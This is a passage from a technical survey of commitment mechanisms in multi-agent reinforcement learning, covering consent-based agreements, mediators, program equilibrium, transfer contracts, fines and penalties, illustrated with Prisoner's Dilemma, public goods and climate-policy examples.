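Agent 2 follows the same strategy with the roles reversed, so both accept mutual cooperation and get −1. If agent 1 proposes defection instead, agent 2 refuses, and agent 1 gets −2 at best. If agent 1 refuses the cooperative plan, it also gets −2 at best. Changing its action policy has no effect, because the agreement is always in force.

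### Learning what others will accept

The learning method, differentiable commitment learning (DCL), trains all three policies to raise the agent's own return. Let $Q_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ be agent $i$'s expected return when the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and then carry on with their current policies. Agent $i$'s value in state $s$ is

$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}[\text{all accept}]\, Q_i(s, \mathbf{m}) + \left(1 - \mathbf{1}[\text{all accept}]\right) Q_i(s, \mathbf{a})\right],$$

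where $\mathbf{m}$ comes from the proposal policies and $\mathbf{a}$ from the action policies.

The action policy learns only from steps without an agreement, because it has no influence on what happens under one. This is why the trained agents cooperate under an agreement and defect without one. The commitment policy depends on the difference $Q_i(s, \mathbf{m}) - Q_i(s, \mathbf{a})$, and an agent's decision changes the outcome only when everyone else has accepted.

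A proposal affects an agent's return in two ways. It determines what the agent will do if the plan goes through, and it changes the chance that the others accept. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that agent 2 always proposes cooperation, agent 1 accepts every plan, and both defect without an agreement. Agent 1 proposes cooperation with probability $p$. Agent 2 accepts with probability $y$ if agent 1 has proposed cooperation and with probability $z$ if it has proposed defection. Agent 1's expected reward is then

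$$-2 + py + 2(1-p)z,$$

which changes by $y - 2z$ for each unit of $p$. Proposing cooperation pays only if agent 2 accepts the fair plan more than twice as often as the exploitative one. If agent 2 accepts everything half the time, as an untrained network might, the slope is −0.5 and agent 1 learns to propose defection. Once agent 2 has learned to refuse exploitative plans, $z$ is close to zero and agent 1 does better to propose cooperation.

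DCL differentiates through agent 2's commitment policy to calculate how a change in agent 1's proposal would change agent 2's probability of accepting. An ordinary policy-gradient learner could discover this from many refused proposals, but Zhu and colleagues argue that the direct calculation gives better estimates and avoids treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Proposals and acceptances are discrete choices, which normally have no useful derivative, so DCL samples them with Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces a discrete choice with a smooth approximation during training.

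In the centralised version of DCL, agents differentiate through one another's actual policy networks during training. In the decentralised version, each agent estimates the others' policies and differentiates through those estimates. The decentralised version is closer to a setting where the agents have different owners, who would have little reason to share their networks.

Even so, the agents may settle on mutual defection because they never try good enough proposals. An optional incentive-compatibility term addresses this. It rests on the condition that the joint plan should, on average, give every agent at least what it would get without an agreement. When a plan falls short for some agent, training adds a penalty to the objective of each proposal policy:

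$$\lambda \sum_j \min\left\{0,\; Q_j(s, \mathbf{m}) - Q_j(s, \mathbf{a})\right\}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, a plan for mutual cooperation gives both agents 1 more than they would otherwise get, so there is no penalty. A plan in which agent 1 defects and agent 2 cooperates leaves agent 2 with 1 less than it would otherwise get, so the penalty is $\lambda$. The slope for agent 1 becomes $y - 2z + \lambda$, which is positive for any $\lambda$ above 0.5 even when agent 2 accepts each plan half the time.

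The sum covers every agent, so the term penalises an agent for proposing a plan that would hurt someone else. Zhu and colleagues say this does not sacrifice self-interest, because agents can still refuse any plan. That is true of the commitment policy, but the proposal policy no longer learns from the agent's own reward alone. An owner who cared only about that reward might remove the term, at least if the agent's partners accept bad offers.

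### Results against other methods

Zhu and colleagues compared DCL with three other methods, averaging each method's results over ten random seeds. The first was independent learning with proximal policy optimization, the second let agents agree to transfer reward to each other, and the third was the mediator from *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023). A mediator is a separate agent that acts for any agents that choose to hand over their moves. Its naive version maximises those agents' total reward, and its constrained version must also make handing over worthwhile.

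In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both versions of DCL reached mutual cooperation, for a total reward of −2. The decentralised version fluctuated more during training because its early estimates of the other agent were poor. The naive mediator came second. The constrained mediator settled on neither cooperation nor defection, and the transfer method soon ended in mutual defection, as independent learning did.

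The grid game turns the same dilemma into a sequence of moves. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of four squares and move one square forward or back at each of 16 steps. At every step, each square an agent has advanced adds 1 to its own reward and subtracts 2 from the other agent's. If both stay at home, each gets 0. If both cross to the far side, each gets 3 − 6 = −3 at every step. Advancing is the dominant strategy. DCL agents gradually learned to stay at home and reached a return of zero, but agents using the other methods did not.

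The ranking is less conclusive than it looks because Zhu and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves. They used released code for the mediator and the transfer method, but gave every method the same learning rates and network sizes, which may have suited some better than others. They also list an exploration bonus for DCL and the mediator but not for the other two methods. More exploration might have helped agents find an acceptable transfer, though it could not have made independent learners cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is dominant. They also note that they did not specially choose a set of contracts for the transfer method.

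Ivanov and colleagues' results support the naive mediator's good performance. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 7 while its partner gets −5. Both agents handed over their moves at least 96% of the time, and the mediator cooperated for both with probability 0.979. It almost always defected when only one agent had handed over its move, so neither agent could exploit the other by staying out. The constraints are unnecessary in a game like this, because maximising the members' reward already makes handing over the move the best choice. The constrained mediator's failure in the later comparison therefore looks more like a training problem than a flaw in the idea. Zhu and colleagues similarly point to inaccurate value estimates and an objective that shifts during training.

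### Near-total agreement with free riders

Zhu and colleagues also tested DCL with the incentive-compatibility term on a public goods game with 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents. Each agent decides whether to put one unit into a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally among all the agents. The paper's formula omits the division by the number of agents, but the reported totals fit equal shares. An agent that contributes gives up one unit and gets back less than one from it, so without an agreement nobody should contribute.

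Agents in every group unanimously accepted more than 99% of joint plans, but the total reward is less impressive. Each contribution raises the total by 0.5, so the average number of contributing agents can be inferred from the reported rewards.

| Agents | Agreement rate | Total reward | Total if all contribute | Implied contributors | Fewest contributors who all gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
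| 3 | 0.994 | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 3.659 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 7 |

The last two columns almost match. If four of five agents contribute, each of the five gets 1.2, so the contributors gain 0.2 and the free rider gains 1.2. If only three contribute, each agent gets 0.9 and the contributors lose 0.1, so they should refuse. The agents seem to have settled on plans with about as many free riders as the contributors would accept.

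These plans meet the consent rule, since everyone does better than with no agreement. But unanimous acceptance is a poor measure of cooperation. In the ten-agent game, 99.1% of plans passed, yet the group still missed about a quarter of the available gain. The benefits were also very unequal. When seven agents contribute, each gains 0.05, while each free rider gains 1.05.

Training time rose from 4 hours with two agents to 32 hours with ten. The number of possible joint plans doubles with each extra agent, so even training with ten agents is a modest test of how the method scales.

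### Hold-outs

A hold-out is a party that refuses an agreement from which the group as a whole would gain. Under the consent rule, a single hold-out can block the agreement. Suppose an agreement would raise nine agents' payoffs by 1 each and lower a tenth agent's by 0.1. The tenth refuses, and the group forgoes a total gain of 8.9. The other agents would gain enough to compensate the tenth, but they may have no way to do so if the agreement only removes actions. Agreements that include payments can solve this, provided the parties consent to the payments too.

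An agent that would gain from an agreement may also refuse it, hoping for better terms. It might insist that everyone else contribute while it keeps its unit. This can work if the others believe it will keep refusing, but if several agents try it at once, too few contributors remain and the agreement fails.

Parties can also refuse a good agreement by mistake, and the chance that at least one does so rises as the group grows. If ten parties each accept a good agreement 99% of the time, independently of one another, all ten accept it 90% of the time. With a hundred parties, that falls to 37%. Learning to accept also becomes harder. If ten untrained agents each accept at random half the time, the other nine all accept only about one plan in 512, so an agent's decision rarely affects its reward.

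A partial coalition binds only the agents that accept, so no single agent can veto it. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator works this way, letting an agent that declines act for itself while the mediator acts for the rest. Their three-agent public goods game doubles the pool and shares it equally among all three. If all three contribute, each gets 1. If only two contribute, each of them gets 1/3 and the outsider gets 4/3.

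The naive mediator contributes on behalf of its members whenever there are at least two. In equilibrium, only two of the three agents join, because the third does better outside. Every agent would rather be the outsider, but if one of the two members left, the mediator would stop contributing for the other, and both would get 0. With two members, the total reward is 2, compared with 3 if all three joined.

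The constrained mediator reduces the advantage of staying out. Its incentive-compatibility constraint requires members to do at least as well inside the coalition as they would outside, and its encouragement constraint requires outsiders to do no better than they would by joining. The mediator always contributes when the coalition has three members, but with two it contributes with probability 0.75, which lowers the outsider's expected reward to 1, the same as it would get by joining. This also lowers the two members' reward from 1/3 to 0.25.

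Ivanov and colleagues found that a mediator could learn this strategy. With two members, it contributed with probability 0.774, close to the theoretical 0.75. The two mediators' average rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, differed much more in bigger groups.

| Agents | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
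| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

With the naive mediator, 66% of agents in the group of three joined, compared with 12% in the group of 25. With the constrained mediator, more than 90% joined in all three groups.

In a repeated version with three agents, the constrained mediator's average reward rose from 0.478 to 0.986 when agents joined for ten steps at a time instead of one. Joining then had to benefit each agent only on average over the ten steps, so the mediator was freer to choose actions that lowered an agent's reward at any one of them.

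Ivanov and colleagues stress that their mediator only cooperates less when the coalition is incomplete and doesn't punish outsiders. Whether this counts as a threat depends on what the outsider's payoff is compared with. The outsider gets less than the 4/3 it could have had from a more generous coalition, but much more than the 0 it would get if nobody contributed. The sabotage threat, by contrast, leaves agent 1 worse off than it would be without any commitments.

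Majority rule deals with hold-outs by binding them against their will. In the three-agent game, two votes would be enough to make everyone contribute, but also to make the third agent contribute alone. That agent would then get −1/3 while the other two got 2/3 each. The total would still rise from 0 to 1, so the outcome would pass a test based on total reward. Majority rule therefore gives up the assurance that no party has to accept less than its no-agreement value.

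Agents can still use voting to choose which terms to offer, if each agent then decides for itself whether to accept them. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, players vote on which mediator to make available and then each choose whether to delegate their moves to it.

### Conditional commitments and programs

Agents can also consent without a shared plan, by making conditional commitments. With the commitment devices that Kalai and colleagues studied, an agent consents by choosing a device that commits it to cooperate, given the other agent's device. It can also choose to make no commitment.

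Such commitments can be circular. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives an example in which two people are deciding whether to go on holiday. Player 1 will go if and only if player 2 goes, but player 2 will go if and only if player 1 stays at home, so no outcome fits both commitments. If each player instead commits to go only if the other does, they can either both go or both stay.

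Bastianello and Ismail accept an outcome if it is the only one consistent with the players' promises, or if every player likes it at least as much as any other consistent outcome. They treat everything else as a disagreement, which gives all the players the worst payoff in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that each promise to match the other could both cooperate or both defect. Mutual cooperation is better for both, so it becomes the outcome.

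Consent can be less valuable when disagreement has severe consequences. Bastianello and Ismail found that if disagreement gives each player the worst payoff in the game, every possible outcome can be supported as an equilibrium with four or more players. The players can choose commitments under which any lone deviation causes disagreement, so no player gains by leaving even a terrible arrangement, although each is free to change its commitment.

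The number of possible commitments also grows quickly with the number of partners. An agent with two actions and one partner has four: always cooperate, always defect, match the partner, or do the opposite. With nine partners who also have two actions each, it has $2^{512}$, a number with 155 digits. In a Markov commitment game, the same agent only proposes one of two actions and then accepts or refuses a single plan.

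In program equilibrium, the commitments are computer programs. Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that players submit programs that can read each other's source code, according to DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate, and each player gets −1. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets −2 at best. Comparing source code avoids circularity because neither program has to run the other to predict its move.

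This program's weakness is that it defects against any program that isn't an exact copy, even one that would behave identically. The problem is especially serious for learning agents, because two neural networks trained separately will almost never have the same weights, even if they have learned the same behaviour. Later researchers have designed more robust programs, which DiGiovanni and Clifton build on. Agents also have to reveal their code, whereas a party to a Markov commitment game reveals only the action it proposes for the current step.

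### When consent depends on private information

Some agreements fail because a party cannot safely reveal what the others need to know. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and the two go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and country 2 fights if its army is in fact strong.

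Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would then gain by attacking that place, whereas it would not risk an attack if it had to guess. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries go to war even though it harms both sides.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional as well. Each player chooses a device that does the following:

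- If all the other players have chosen the agreed devices, it reveals its owner's private information to them and takes the agreed action.
- If a player has chosen a different device, it withholds the information from that player and shares it with the rest, who then punish the deviator.

Country 2 can now admit inspectors on the condition that country 1 has committed not to exploit what they find. The two can settle the dispute using accurate information, which also helps with the problem of wrong estimates. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its punishment payoff. These include all such outcomes that are efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse.

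The punishment payoff can be a very low floor. It is the most a player can get when the others do everything they can to hold its payoff down, which in many games they would never do in ordinary play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it equals the no-agreement value of −2, because defecting is both the ordinary behaviour and the harshest punishment. Adding sabotage to the game lowers the floor to −5, and the theorem then also covers agreements that agent 1 would accept only because of the punishment. The theorem assumes that players can verify what others disclose and read their commitments, which DiGiovanni and Clifton say current systems cannot do.

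### Restrictions without consent

A designer can also impose restrictions before the agents start. Tennenholtz's earlier paper with Yoav Shoham, *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995), studies social laws, which forbid every agent in a system from taking certain actions in certain states, much as traffic rules restrict drivers. In the notation for agreements, a social law fixes $R_i(s)$ for all agents from the first step, and the agents don't decide whether to accept it. A useful law still leaves the agents able to achieve their goals.

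Under a social law, no agent can hold out, and agents need no time to negotiate. But the designer has to judge what each agent would gain or lose, and an agent cannot refuse the law if the designer misjudges it. Social laws therefore suit a fleet of warehouse robots with one owner better than agents that represent competing firms. To get closer to consent, the designer could check that every agent's return is at least as high with the law as without it, but the check would rely on the designer's estimates instead of the agents' own.

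*When does restricting your opponent's freedom hurt you?* (Pei, 2016) analyses two-player games in which one player can remove some of her opponent's actions before they play. If she can leave her opponent with a single action, she can do at least as well as she would without restricting him. Her equilibrium payoff in the unrestricted game is an average over the actions he might take, so at least one of those actions gives her that average or more, and she can leave him only that one. But if she can remove only a limited number of actions, Pei shows that she may do strictly better to remove none, because her opponent will choose differently among the remaining actions and the new equilibrium can be worse for her.

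In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect of this power depends on who has it. If only agent 1 can restrict the other, it removes agent 2's option to defect and then defects itself. Agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets −3. Agent 2 would have refused this one-sided arrangement under the consent rule. The table shows what happens if both agents have the power and use it at the same time.

| | Agent 2 removes agent 1's defection | Agent 2 does not |
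|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 removes agent 2's defection** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Agent 1 does not** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Each agent's best choice is now to remove the other's option to defect, whatever the other does. Both must then cooperate, and both do better than in the ordinary game, although neither agreed to anything.

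## Enforcing agreements with payments and penalties

An agreement can leave every action available and change what the actions earn instead. The commitment device then doesn't need to control the agents' moves, but it has to observe them and be able to adjust rewards. Write $\tau_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the amount that the agreement adds to party $i$'s reward when the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. While the agreement is in force, the party's reward is

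$$r_i(s, \mathbf{a}) + \tau_i(s, \mathbf{a}).$$

In a transfer contract, one party receives the reward that another gives up, so the transfers add up to zero across the parties. A fine takes reward from a party without giving it to another. In both cases, the designer has to work out how much reward a party must lose for a breach.

### How large the payment has to be

Suppose the two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays $T$ to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

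| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3 + T, −T |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −T, −3 + T | −2, −2 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets $-1$ by cooperating and $-T$ by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets $-3 + T$ by cooperating and $-2$ by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases if $T$ is above 1, so it is the dominant strategy. Both agents gain by signing because they each get $-1$ instead of the $-2$ from mutual defection. Since both cooperate, neither has to pay.

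The contract also reverses the direction of learning. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the probabilities of cooperating, agent 1's expected reward becomes

$$(T - 1)\,p_1 + (2 - T)\,p_2 - 2.$$

When the transfer $T$ exceeds 1, independent learners that drifted toward defection at $T = 0$ drift toward cooperation, with no change to their learning rule. A transfer barely above 1 works in theory but gives a weak signal. At $T = 1.1$, the slope toward cooperation is only a tenth as steep as the slope toward defection at $T = 0$.

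*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) uses a transfer of 1.5 in its Prisoner's Dilemma example. With the payoffs above, that amount gives each agent half of the pair's total reward, whatever they do, so their interests coincide. If the transfer exceeds 2, each agent would like the other to breach. At $T = 3$, a cooperator gets 0 if its partner defects and −1 if its partner cooperates, so it would gain by tricking the partner into a breach. A fine that goes to nobody avoids creating this incentive.

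A fine just above 1 is enough only if the device detects every defection. If it detects a defection with probability $q$ and then imposes a fine $F$, the expected fine is $qF$, which must exceed 1 to deter defection. For example, if the device detects one defection in four, the fine must be above 4.

A larger fine cannot always make up for poor monitoring, because monitoring can also punish the innocent. Suppose the device fines a cooperator by mistake with probability $f$. Cooperating beats defecting only if $(q - f)F > 1$. A party that cooperates also expects to lose $fF$ to mistaken fines, so it will sign only if $fF$ is at most 1. A fine can meet both conditions only if the device is more than twice as likely to fine a defector as a cooperator. With $q = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$, the fine must be above 2.5 and no higher than 10. With $f = 0.3$, the fine would have to be above 5 to deter defection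 but at most about 3.3 for the parties to sign, so no fine works.

Transfers handle mistakes better than fines. If the device wrongly accuses two cooperators equally often, each receives as much as it pays on average, so neither loses. But raising a transfer or fine beyond what a party has to lose adds no deterrence. A party with only 2 to lose will defect if the device catches fewer than half of its breaches, however large the stated fine.

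### Formal contracting

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the 2022 paper, adds a stage before a Markov game in which agents can agree to a transfer contract. An agent proposes a contract from a given set, and the others accept or reject it. If all accept, the contract adds its transfers to the agents' rewards for the rest of the game. If any agent rejects it, they play the game without transfers.

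The main theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game leads to socially optimal behaviour, meaning behaviour that gives the highest total return. This requires that the game be fully observable, so that agents see the whole state, and that the set of contracts be rich enough. The 2022 paper adds that a smaller set of contracts is enough if deviations are detectable.

The two-agent case shows why the bad equilibria disappear. Agent 1 makes an offer, and agent 2 accepts anything that beats its no-agreement value, because refusing would cost it reward. If the best possible total return is $W$ and agent 2's no-agreement value is $v_2$, agent 1 can keep almost

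$$W - v_2.$$

Agent 1's offer can't change $v_2$, so agent 1 does best by offering a contract that leads to the highest total. Agent 2 decides alone after seeing the offer, so refusing a better deal is never its best reply, whereas mutual refusal remained an equilibrium in the Markov commitment game.

The theorem concerns only the total payoff, so the agents may share it unequally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $W$ is −2 and $v_2$ is −2, so agent 1 can keep nearly 0. Agent 1 could propose a contract in which a defector pays 1.5 and agent 2 also pays agent 1 a flat fee just under 1. Both would cooperate, agent 1 would get almost 0, and agent 2 would get just over −2. A designer who wants a more equal split can allow only contracts that treat both agents alike, or let the agents take turns proposing.

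Haupt and colleagues also prove that richer sets of contracts raise welfare even when agents see only part of the state. The proof assumes that agents find the equilibrium. In training, a learner has to search the set by trial and error, so a larger set may give worse results even if it contains a better contract. Haupt and colleagues therefore describe the choice of contracts as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

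That trade-off may help explain why the transfer method ended in mutual defection when Zhu and colleagues tested it without specially choosing its contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any symmetric contract with a transfer below 1 leaves defection dominant. Agents get −2 with or without such a contract, so trying one teaches them nothing about the contracts that work.

Learning to use contracts is also difficult, because a contract is worth signing only if the agents know how to behave under it, and they can learn that only while it is in force. An agent that meets a contract early in training will probably act badly under it, conclude that contracts are worthless and stop accepting them. Haupt and colleagues address this with a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). It borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains one agent for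 many possible weightings of several goals.

MOCA has two stages:

1. Training draws contracts at random and puts them in force without asking for consent. Each agent sees the terms and learns how to act under them.
2. The agents learn which contracts to propose and accept, now that their behaviour under each one is settled.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents would learn in the first stage to defect when the transfer is below 1 and to cooperate when it is above 1. In the second stage, a proposer would earn −2 by proposing a transfer below 1 and −1 by proposing one above 1, a difference it can easily learn from.

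The experiments cover one-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. Two of the simulations, Cleanup and Harvest, are standard tests in the field. In Cleanup, agents earn reward by picking apples, which grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean, but cleaning itself earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so an agent that strips a patch bare destroys it for everyone.

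The contracts attach a payment to the action that affects the other agents. In Cleanup, the other agents pay an agent that cleans. In Harvest, an agent that picks an apple from a sparse patch pays the others. Each contract needs only one number, the size of the payment, so agents can search the whole range. But the designer has already solved much of the problem by identifying which action matters. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* presents its welfare results for these two games in charts, without stating the values. The results therefore support the claim that contracts help, but give less precise evidence of how much.

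### Would anyone agree to clean the river?

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* argues that contracts that only specify actions would fail in Cleanup, because no agent would agree to clean the river while others pick the apples. Payments solve this problem by compensating the agent that cleans.

Suppose two agents each pick 1 apple per step if neither cleans. If one of them cleans all the time, it picks none and the other picks 10 per step. An action-only agreement that makes agent 1 the permanent cleaner gives it 0, less than the 1 it gets without an agreement, so agent 1 refuses and the objection holds for this agreement.

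But the agents could take turns. If they swap roles at every step, each picks 10 apples every second step, an average of 5, and both should accept. The turns can't be too long, because the agent that cleans first has to wait for its reward. With a discount factor of 0.96 and turns of $k$ steps, the first cleaner's share of the discounted harvest is

$$\frac{0.96^k}{1 + 0.96^k}.$$

Its no-agreement value is a tenth of that harvest, so it accepts only turns of up to 53 steps. A mask must also hold the second agent to its part of the deal after the first finishes cleaning.

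Even when only one agent can clean, the other can compensate it in kind. For example, agent 2 could agree to stay out of the orchard part of the time so that agent 1 can pick. The objection is therefore strong against contracts that cover a single step or assign one agent a fixed role, but much weaker against longer agreements with obligations on both sides.

Payments are even more flexible. If agent 2 pays agent 1 to clean, agent 1 accepts any wage above 1 apple per step, and agent 2 accepts any wage below 9. Neither has to plan a schedule or wait for a turn. Payments can also persuade a hold-out to agree, such as the agent that vetoed a gain of 1 for each of nine others because it would lose 0.1. If each of the nine pays it 0.02, it receives 0.18, which more than covers its loss.

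A wage may be high enough for an agent to accept an agreement but too low for it to comply. Suppose agent 1 could leave the river for a moment and pick 5 of the 10 apples. Ignoring the later effect on the river, it keeps cleaning only if the wage is above 5. If a mask stops agent 1 from leaving the river, any wage between 1 and 9 would work, so combining payments with a mask gives the parties more room to bargain.

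Zhu and colleagues object to reward transfers because changing agents' rewards may be infeasible. Changing them is easy in a simulation, where rewards are numbers in a program. Outside a simulation, it depends on what the rewards measure. Two trading programs that maximise their owners' profits can pay each other money, but a delivery robot that scores points for punctuality can't transfer those points to another robot.

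Payments that lose value in transfer are a more serious problem for compensation than for deterrence. Suppose each unit paid is worth only half a unit to the recipient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation remains dominant as long as a defector must pay more than 1, because deterrence depends only on how much the defector loses. But if agent 2 pays agent 1 a wage, agent 2 has to give up at least 2 apples for agent 1 to gain 1.

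Payments also work only on agents that respond to them. A fine has no effect on a fixed policy unless the agent already takes account of the terms when it acts. A mask constrains any policy immediately, including one that has finished training, but it requires control over the agent's actions. An outside enforcer has no such control over a sovereign state or a competitor's software, so payments and penalties may be the only outside enforcement available against such parties.

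### Penalty contracts in the Gifting game

Hughes and colleagues tested penalties in the Gifting game as an alternative to their one-step masked contracts. Players offered and signed contracts as before, but each party then had six time steps to take the promised action. A party that failed received a reward of −1. After keeping or breaking a contract, a player could sign another.

Hughes and colleagues explain that agents find it hard to learn to sign such contracts because they can avoid the penalty either by keeping a contract or by never signing one. Early in training, the agents move randomly. If each time step is one player's turn, a party gets two chances in six steps to take one particular action out of three. It misses both with probability 4/9, so it loses about 0.44 points on average by signing, which is more than the one third of a point it gets from a three-way tie. The contract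 policy therefore learns to refuse every contract before the agents are competent enough to keep one.

To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues gave the agents a "trembling hand", the game theory term for sometimes making unintended choices. At every step, the mechanism looked for two players without a contract, picked a random contract for them and made each offer it with probability at least 0.5. If the two choices are independent, the pair signs at least a quarter of the time. The agents kept gaining experience of contracts as their play improved. The researchers switched off the forced offers when they measured performance.

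MOCA solves the same problem in much the same way. Both methods suspend the consent rule during training so that agents can learn what an agreement is worth before deciding whether to accept it.

In the one experiment that Hughes and colleagues ran with penalties, the agents first learned to discard their chips and signed contracts committing them to do so. They later discovered gifting contracts and began competing to form pairs, and two-way ties replaced three-way ties.

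The agents gifted less than they had with masks. Hughes and colleagues think this is probably because parties sometimes broke their contracts, so some of the fear and greed that drive discarding remained. The penalty is unlikely to have been too small, because a player that breaks a contract and wins outright gets 1 instead of the one half it would get from a tie, and that gain is smaller than the penalty.

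The penalty experiment also used a learning rate about 3.6 times as high as the mask experiment's and a bonus for random behaviour about 2.8 times as large. More random moves would by themselves cause more broken promises. With both settings changed, the comparison can't show how much of the drop in gifting came from replacing masks with penalties.

### Penalties on climate commitments

The same tension between enforcing promises and getting agents to make them appears in a study of simulated climate policy. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, trained four identical agents, each representing an idealised country, in a simulation that runs from 2016 to 2085. Every year, each agent sets its effort on energy, methane and land use to 0, 0.5 or 1, and decides how much to invest in protection against climate damage.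 Each agent pays for its own efforts, but all four benefit from less warming.

Each year, the agents negotiate in pairs before acting. An agent promises a level of methane abatement and requests a level in return, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If an agent accepts several commitments, the highest one applies. If its effort falls short of that level, it pays a fixed penalty. Each agent learns to maximise its own return through proximal policy optimization.

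When the penalty was zero, the agreements had little effect. With damage costs at the medium setting, the agents' total reward ranged from −89.50 to −88.15 over three training runs. A fixed policy in which all four agents made the same moderate effort would have given −87.12. To show the incentive to do less behind this result, Moll-Elsborg and colleagues reduced one agent's effort in the fixed policy. That agent's reward rose from −21.78 to −21.69, while the rewards of the other three each fell to −21.87.

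The table shows the results with penalties, again at medium damage costs. Total reward includes climate damage and the cost of policies but not the penalties.

| Penalty | Total reward | Peak warming | Mean accepted effort per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.539 to 1.560 | not reported |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.470 to 1.483 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.467 to 1.473 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
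| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.467 to 1.476 | 0.00 to 0.32 |

Even the low penalty raised total reward above that of the equal-effort policy, although agents still violated between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments. The medium and high penalties both eliminated violations, but under the high penalty agents accepted much less ambitious commitments, and at least one accepted none.

The earlier calculation about mistaken fines suggests a reason. A learning agent sometimes falls short by accident because it is still experimenting. Larger penalties increase the loss from each accident and make demanding commitments less attractive. A commitment to zero effort is always safe because an agent cannot fall short of it. The number of agreements signed is therefore a poor measure of their value.

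The design of the penalty may have made this worse. An agent that promises full effort pays the same amount whether it delivers half or nothing, so once it expects to miss the target, it has no reason to get close. A penalty proportional to the shortfall would give the agent a reason to deliver more even when it expects to fall short, and would make ambitious promises less risky.

The evidence that high penalties discourage ambitious promises is clearer than the evidence that they harm the climate. Peak warming was almost the same with medium and high penalties, and clearly lower than with none. The worst high-penalty run had a total reward as low as some runs without penalties, but its peak warming was still low. The low reward therefore probably came from costly policies or from the timing of warming. Each setting had only three runs, so one unusual run can widen a range considerably.

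Moll-Elsborg and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. Real countries differ in wealth, exposure to damage and bargaining power. The Paris Agreement also has many members and relies on transparency, reputation and reciprocity, with no central authority to impose penalties.

### Promises of payment that need no consent

So far, every party had to accept a contract before its payments applied. An agent can also make a binding promise to pay on its own, which can help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose agent 1 promises to pay agent 2 slightly more than 1 for cooperating. Cooperation becomes agent 2's dominant strategy, and agent 1 does best to defect. Agent 1 then gets almost −1 and agent 2 slightly more than −2, so both do better than under mutual defection. If agent 1 instead gave up its own option to defect, it would get −3.

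If both agents make such a promise, both cooperate. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives this example for the same game with 1 added to every payoff, then uses a result from Jackson and Wilkie (2005) to show that it does not generalise. When players can make unlimited promises at the same time, every equilibrium may be inefficient, even if the game had an efficient equilibrium without promises.

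Geffner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and choose whether to swerve.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total payoff is highest, at 3, when only player 1 swerves. Player 1 can avoid this outcome by promising player 2 a payment of 20 if it happens. Swerving while player 2 goes straight would then leave player 1 with −19, which is worse than a crash. Going straight becomes player 1's dominant strategy, so player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 never makes the payment and gets 2 instead of 1, while player 2 gets 0 instead of 2.

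The promise harms player 2 even though it only offers player 2 money. Player 2 would have refused the promise if it could, to keep the chance of getting a payoff of 2. A consent rule for transfer contracts should therefore cover recipients as well as payers.

A right of refusal also allows better deals. In another of their examples, each player chooses A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. If they choose differently, each gets −2. The only equilibrium is for both to choose A, even though they would get a total of 7 if both chose B.

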